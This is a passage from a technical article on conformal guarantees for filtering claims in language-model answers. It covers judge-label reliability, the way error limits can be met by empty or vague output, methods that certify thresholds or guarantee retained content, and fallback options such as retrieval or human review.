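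These planted claims are designed to be hard to detect, so the results are a stress test, not an estimate of everyday failure rates. Ordinary changes in the questions may be easier to handle. *CoFact* gives more weight to calibration answers that resemble the current questions and updates the weights as the questions change. It proves a limit on the gap between the actual error rate and the target. Reweighting can restore the guarantee, but it does not make the claim scores more accurate. When Noh and colleagues resampled their calibration answers for a similar purpose, the filter kept much less text.

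### How far to trust a language model as judge

GPT-5 nano labelled which claims were supported and which answers were sufficient. To check the claim labels, Chen and colleagues had two graduate students label 200 claims from the biographies. GPT-5 nano's labels matched one student's on 76.5% of claims and the other's on 77.0%. The two students' labels matched each other on 73.0%.

The model therefore agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with each other, but none of these rates is high. If two people each marked a random three quarters of the claims as supported, they would agree 62.5% of the time. In a separate check of 300 claims by Amatya and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 78%. The paper also reports this agreement corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the result was only 0.50.

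Errors in the labels can cause empty answers. Suppose every answer consists of ten true claims, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of claims at random. About 40% of the answers then appear to contain at least one false claim. Chen and colleagues told GPT-5 nano to mark ambiguous claims as unsupported, which makes this kind of mistake more likely. Amatya and colleagues found the same tendency in a different automatic checker. Where both annotators agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

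Judgements of relevance were similarly uneven. The language model that removed filler was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Because many of the removed claims were relevant, the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits on the effect of removing filler.

Chen and colleagues did not report a human check of the sufficiency judgements, which are harder to make. For a biography, the judge must decide how much is enough without a list of required facts. For mathematics, the instructions do not specify how much work the reader may do. The equations left in Mohri and Hashimoto's problem about treeks and squigs would be enough for a capable solver, but perhaps not for a struggling student. A very capable judge could solve the problem from the question alone, so the rating may depend on the judge's ability as well as on the text. For questions with a known answer,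 a stricter test is whether the filtered text states it.

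## Can a guarantee require informativeness?

An operator who finds that most answers are empty could add a second requirement. For example, the operator could require that at most 10% of answers contain an unsupported claim and that at least 60% of true claims survive filtering. Deleting every claim always meets the first requirement but fails the second. Whether any threshold meets both depends on how well the claim scores separate true claims from false ones.

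### What the claim scores have to achieve

Suppose a threshold keeps a share r of the true claims and a share f of the false ones. If the scores carry no information about truth, true and false claims have the same distribution of scores. Then r equals f at every threshold, as Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*.

Suppose half of a model's answers contain one false claim and the other half contain none. If a filter keeps a fraction f of false claims, a filtered answer contains an error with probability f/2. To keep this probability at or below 10%, f can be at most 20%. With uninformative scores, the filter keeps true and false claims at the same rate, so it also keeps at most 20% of the true claims. For a 5% error limit, it keeps at most 10%. The same limits apply when a filter withholds whole answers at random. Neither more calibration data nor a different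 way of choosing the threshold can change them.

Filtering with a useful score keeps more true claims than false ones. In the table below, a claim's score is how many of five extra answers support it. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Supporting answers required | True claims kept | False claims kept | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 85% | 30% | 15% |
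| 3 | 70% | 16% | 8% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | 4% | 2% |

With this score, the operator can limit errors to 10% of answers and keep at least 60% of the true claims by requiring three supporting answers. The operator can't keep 60% under a 5% limit, because requiring three supporting answers leaves errors in 8% of answers and requiring four keeps only 40% of the true claims. Choosing between the two settings at random, with the looser one used a quarter of the time, would reduce errors to exactly 5% of answers but keep only 47.5% of the true claims. No rule that judges each claim by this count alone can keep more without exceeding that limit. To keep 60% within the 5% limit, the operator needs a score that keeps that share of the true claims while letting through at most 10% of the false ones.

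How good a score can become depends on what information is available to it. Xu and colleagues studied facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise. They considered the limiting case in which plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones. If the scores hold at most R units of information per fact, then

f ≥ exp(−(R + h(r))/r),

where h(r) measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability r. The units are nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. With three nats per fact, a filter that keeps every true statement must also accept at least 5% of the false ones. For a birthday, that would be about 18 of the 364 wrong dates. If the filter needs to keep only half of the true statements, the minimum falls to about 0.06%.

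A minimum on retained content can therefore be hard to meet when a model has to rely on memory. The bound holds even if every fact was in the training data. But it depends on the information in the scores, so a verifier that reads a relevant document can do better than the model's memory allows.

### Limiting errors among the answers that appear

One way to keep empty answers from hiding errors is to leave them out of the error rate. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions of selective risk, the average loss among the cases a system answers, and participation, the share of cases it answers. For claim filtering, selective risk is the share of non-empty answers that contain an unsupported claim, and participation is the non-empty rate.

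The usual calibration does not work for the error rate among non-empty answers, because that rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter. The calibration relies on the fact that once a threshold is strict enough to remove every false claim from an answer, all stricter thresholds are safe for that answer too. If two out of ten non-empty answers contain an error, the error rate is 20%. If a stricter threshold then empties five of the eight sound answers but leaves the two with errors, the rate becomes 40%. GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions showed a milder version of this effect above the 85% target.

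The requirement becomes easier to handle as an average. Let A be 1 if an answer is non-empty and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if it contains an unsupported claim and 0 otherwise. As long as some answers are non-empty, the error rate among them is at most α exactly when

E[A(F − α)] ≤ 0.

At a 10% limit, each non-empty answer with an error adds 0.9 to the total, and each error-free one subtracts 0.1. Nine error-free answers therefore offset one with an error, while empty answers add nothing. The coin-tossing filter fails this test because it shows raw answers with a 40% error rate, however rarely it shows them.

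An operator might try many thresholds on the calibration data and choose the loosest one that seems to meet the limit. This favours thresholds that look safe by luck. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), Angelopoulos warns that the standard procedure can fail arbitrarily badly when the loss can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Ye and colleagues construct an exact counterexample to an earlier method that chooses thresholds in this way. With 25 calibration cases and a 20% limit, the true error rate among accepted answers is 20.8%, a small excess that still disproves the exact guarantee.

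Angelopoulos showed that how far the error rate can exceed its limit depends on stability, or how much adding or removing one calibration case changes the result. If removing a case barely moves the threshold, the excess can only be slight. A score that ranks answers well tends to produce stable thresholds, because the error rate then crosses its limit at a clear point instead of hovering near it.

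Any remaining slack in the guarantee matters more when few answers are non-empty. Wang, Ye and colleagues point out that if the average in the formula above can exceed zero by an amount s, the error rate among non-empty answers can exceed its limit by s divided by the non-empty rate. If s is one percentage point, the error rate can exceed its limit by two points when half the answers are non-empty, and by ten points when only a tenth are.

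### Testing thresholds, and finding none that pass

The safer approach is to test each threshold statistically before using it. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) developed the procedure that Jiang and colleagues later used to choose how vague their claims should be. The operator must fix the list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data and correct for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the accepted risk δ equally among the candidates, so with 20 candidates and a 5% risk, each has to pass a test at the 0.25% level.

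With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold meets the limit, so the operator can use the same calibration data to pick the one that keeps the most text. If the procedure certifies no threshold, the operator knows that the data do not support the guarantee, although a safe threshold may still exist.

Certification takes a fair amount of data. Suppose an operator tests one threshold against a 5% limit on errors among non-empty answers and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly certifying it. The operator needs at least 59 non-empty calibration answers, even if all of them are fully supported, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 5%. With 20 candidate thresholds and the simple correction, the number rises to 117. Rehman and Yeh's 30 calibration answers could not have certified any threshold this way.

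Rehman and Yeh found a non-empty rate of 17.23% for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, so obtaining 59 non-empty answers would require about 340 calibration answers. Even that many would not help at this threshold, because the pooled estimate is that only about 81% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. The filter would almost certainly fail a test for a 5% limit, even though it has a 95% label under the ordinary guarantee.

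Wang, Ye and colleagues try to relax thresholds further without losing the guarantee. They first use separate data to certify a strict threshold with some margin below the error limit. The final calibration may then loosen the threshold only as far as the margin allows.

An unusual by-product of this method is a minimum share of questions that the system must answer. Each sound answer adds only α to the margin, so a margin of η requires the system to answer at least a share η/α of questions, apart from a small statistical correction. For one model on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the median margin at a 20% limit was 0.0816, which implies that the system answers at least about 41% of questions. On TriviaQA, the same model's median margin was 0.0165, so the guaranteed minimum was only about 8% before the correction. The operator cannot set this minimum in advance because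 it depends on how well the scores and the model perform.

The tests used short answers from open Qwen models. The table compares the new method with the earlier one, which takes the loosest threshold that seems safe. All results are for a 20% error limit and are averaged over 100 random splits, including those in which the method certified nothing.

| Questions and model | Answered, loosest threshold | Errors among answered | Answered, certified method | Errors among answered |
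|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 99.96% | 16.00% | 77.52% | 7.76% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 32B | 99.86% | 4.68% | 99.86% | 4.68% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 63.79% | 20.23% | 38.96% | 10.35% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 34.69% | 19.89% | 0.40% | 12.19% |

Certification did not reduce the number of questions answered on ARC-Challenge, a set of easy science questions, but it left the small model answering almost no questions on TriviaQA. Some of that loss occurred because the method was conservative. With Learn then Test, models answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons, so it is the better starting point for most operators.

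### Why a conditional guarantee still permits silence

Limiting errors among non-empty answers makes the shown text more reliable, but it does not oblige the system to show any. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, separate two kinds of limit. Marginal deployment risk is the expected loss from shown outputs, averaged over all cases. Ordinary claim filtering controls a risk of this kind. Selective deployment risk is the average loss per shown output in a batch:

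E[(total loss of shown outputs) / max(1, number of shown outputs)].

The maximum in the denominator avoids division by zero, so a batch with no outputs counts as having zero risk. A system that shows no answers in nine batches out of ten and one false answer in the tenth has a selective deployment risk of 10%, although everything it shows is false. When batches are large and the system regularly shows answers, the measure is close to the error rate among shown answers. Bai and Jin treat usefulness separately, by choosing scores that maximise a reward for each output while keeping the risk within its limit.

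Vague text can also satisfy a conditional guarantee. If nine answers contain only "It is a bridge" and a tenth gives the wrong opening date, the error rate among non-empty answers is 10%. To prevent this, the error limit would have to apply to answers that are sufficient for the question, so somebody would have to judge sufficiency during calibration.

### Guarantees that important content survives

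Some researchers reverse the promise and guarantee what the output keeps. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, shorten documents by deleting sentences. Their method resembles claim filtering, with importance in place of truth:

1. Have a model score each sentence for importance.
2. Collect calibration documents in which people or a model have marked the important sentences.
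3. For each document, find the highest threshold that still keeps at least a chosen share b of the important sentences.
4. Arrange these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌊α(n+1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
5. Keep every sentence in a new document that scores at or above this threshold.

The guarantee is

Pr(the summary keeps at least a share b of the important sentences) ≥ 1 − α.

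With 100 calibration documents and α at 20%, the method uses the 20th-lowest threshold. The usual ranking argument applies because lowering the threshold can only add sentences. Returning the whole document would meet this guarantee but be useless, just as an empty answer meets the guarantee against errors but is useless.

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on earnings calls, customer-service conversations, news articles, scientific papers and doctor-patient conversations. On the earnings calls, average success over 400 random splits stayed close to the theoretical range. The table shows how much the method could remove using Gemini 2.5 Flash's importance scores when the goal was to keep 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of documents.

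| Documents | Sentences marked important | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | 10% | 37% |
| Customer-service conversations | 27% | 49% |
| News articles | 10% | 26% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 81% | 14% |

The guarantee limits the omission of important sentences but not the length of the summary. The summary of an earnings call kept about 63% of the sentences, although only 10% were important. Even if every important sentence survived, more than four fifths of the summary would be other material. When GPT-4o mini chose the important sentences itself, its summaries were shorter for the same share of important content, but the user could not set that share.

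It also depends on whose idea of importance the calibration labels reflect. Kuwahara and colleagues give the example of a doctor and a hospital administrator, who may want different details from the same clinical notes. Each could label the calibration documents and get a different threshold.

The guarantee covers sentences copied from the document. GPT-4o mini lost some important content when it rewrote the selected sentences into smoother prose. Rewriting still worked much better than asking the model directly for a summary that kept the required share of important content. Direct requests succeeded for only 55% to 70% of documents.

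Applying this method to a model's answer raises a further problem. In summarisation, the source document can usually be taken as given, but the important claims in a model's answer may be false or missing. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) reports a test on biographies in which calibration controlled only how many claims survived. The share of supported claims rose from 41% to just 45%, and none of the filtered answers was fully supported. Calibrating on whole answers at an 80% target made 81.3% of them fully supported, with empty answers counted as successes.

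### Limiting errors and lost content together

An operator could calibrate two thresholds, the lowest that limits errors enough and the highest that keeps enough important content. If the first is no higher than the second, any threshold from the first to the second meets both conditions. Otherwise, no single threshold does with that score and calibration set. However, both guarantees are averages over all possible calibration sets, so they may be weaker for the sets in which the two conditions are compatible.

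Learn then Test handles this more directly because it can test several risks at once. The operator certifies a threshold only if the data rule out both an excessive error rate and an excessive loss of content. The second risk could be the average share of true claims that the filter deletes, or the share of answers that are insufficient.

Even a feasible pair of limits may be hard to certify. In the table of supporting answers, the setting that requires three supporting answers had errors in 8% of answers, and the limit was 10%. If the calibration data showed exactly 8%, an operator testing only this setting at a 5% risk of wrong certification would need about 650 calibration answers. Testing all five settings with the simple correction would require about 1,200. The content requirement is easier to certify here because 70% retention is well above the 60% minimum.

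Other methods search for good combinations of settings. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) looks for settings that no alternative beats on every objective, then tests only those, so it runs fewer tests on poor candidates. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets a minimum acceptance rate and a maximum risk for classification, then looks for the smallest sets of possible labels that satisfy both. *MultiRisk* (2025) handles several limits when changing a threshold reduces one loss but increases another, as happens with errors and lost content. These methods make better use of the scores and data, but they cannot meet both the 5% limit and 60% retention in the example.

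### Starting from a safe model instead of an empty answer

If no looser threshold is safe, a claim filter falls back on deleting every claim. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues developed alongside the limit on the average share of false claims, allows a more useful fallback. It starts with a safe policy, meaning a model or system whose risk is already acceptable, and moves towards a newer policy that is more useful but untested, as far as the calibration data allow.

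The method does this by capping how much more often an output may appear than it would under the safe policy. If the safe policy gives an output with probability p₀ and the new one gives it with probability p₁, the combined policy gives it with a probability proportional to

min(p₁, c × p₀),

where c is the cap. Calibration starts with the smallest cap and raises it while the estimated risk stays within the limit. Since the calibration data came from earlier policies, the method gives more weight to outputs that the combined policy would produce more often.

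Suppose the safe policy gives a general answer 80% of the time and a detailed one 20% of the time, while the new policy gives detailed answers 90% of the time. If 2% of general answers and 20% of detailed ones contain an error, the safe policy has an error rate of 5.6% and the new one 18.2%. With a cap of 0.4, the combined policy gives detailed answers 44% of the time and has an error rate of 10%. Users get more than twice as many detailed answers as under the safe policy. If no cap that allowed more detailed answers had been safe, the system would have kept using the safe policy.

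The guarantee allows a small excess over the limit, and the size of that excess depends on how stable the chosen cap is. It does not ensure any level of usefulness. The safe policy could be a system that nearly always replies "I don't know", and the method would then go back to saying almost nothing. In the medical test, Prinster and colleagues used the simpler threshold method and measured how many true claims survived filtering, but did not guarantee how many would.

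Their other experiments suggest that limiting errors can sometimes make a system more useful. A small language model proposed sequences in a simulated biomolecular design task. Without a limit on errors, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. Moderate limits led to slightly better final designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

### A threshold that changes after every answer

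The methods so far set a threshold before the system goes into use. If questions change over time, an operator may prefer to adjust it after each answer. A simple rule raises the threshold after an error and lowers it otherwise:

new threshold = old threshold + g × (F − α),

where F is 1 if the last answer contained an unsupported claim and 0 otherwise, and g sets the size of the steps. With α at 10% and g at 0.1, an error raises the threshold by 0.09 and any other result lowers it by 0.01.

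As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, its rises and falls must nearly cancel out, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% for any sequence of questions, exchangeable or not. But an empty answer lowers the threshold as much as a useful one does.

Suppose every answer contains one false claim with a score of 0.815 and five true claims with scores of 0.70. The threshold starts at 0.90.

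| Round | Threshold | What the user sees | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | nothing | −0.01 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.89 down to 0.83 | nothing | −0.01 each |
| 9 | 0.82 | nothing | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.81 | the false claim | +0.09 |
| 11 | 0.90 | nothing | −0.01 |

The cycle then repeats forever. The error rate is exactly 10% over every ten rounds, but the user never sees a true claim. After 1,000 questions, the system has given 900 empty answers and 100 false ones.

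Changing the threshold only after non-empty answers would stop empty answers from offsetting later errors. But in this example, the threshold would stay at 0.90 and the system would never answer again. The operator could also track the rate of non-empty answers and raise an alarm if it falls too low. No threshold can produce a useful answer here, because the false claim always scores higher than the true ones.

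### What to do when the demands conflict

If the scores cannot support both demands and the operator does not want to lower the promised level, the system can look for more evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies this idea to language models that judge answers, using two calibrated thresholds to decide whether to give a verdict, retrieve more information or abstain. Choosing both thresholds on the same data requires a statistical correction. The correction reduced the share of cases judged only slightly on TriviaQA and PopQA, but substantially on the harder NQ-Open and HotpotQA. Thresholds chosen without the correction also kept errors within the limit in the tests, but they lack the same proof.

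Retrieval helps only if the new evidence improves the scores, and extra searches made little difference to how often Llama's answers on HotpotQA were non-empty. The operator also has to calibrate the whole process, including the extra search, because searching changes which answers the system gives.

Another option is to pass difficult questions to a person. This can preserve both accuracy and content, but it creates work for reviewers. If GPT-6 Luna returned non-empty answers at the same rate as on Natural Questions, a service with 1,000 questions a day would pass about 830 to reviewers. At five minutes each, that is 69 hours of work a day. The workload can also grow if the questions change. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) calibrates a rule for flagging unsupported citations and finds that recalibrating it for new conditions restores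 the promised catch rate but gives people more citations to review.

If neither more evidence nor a reviewer is available, the system should report that it cannot give an answer that meets the required standard. "I don't know" would be less accurate, since the filter may have deleted a correct answer. The reply should also indicate whether the system found relevant sources, because someone with a medical question may want to read them or take them to a doctor. The operator can then count these replies separately from errors and successes.
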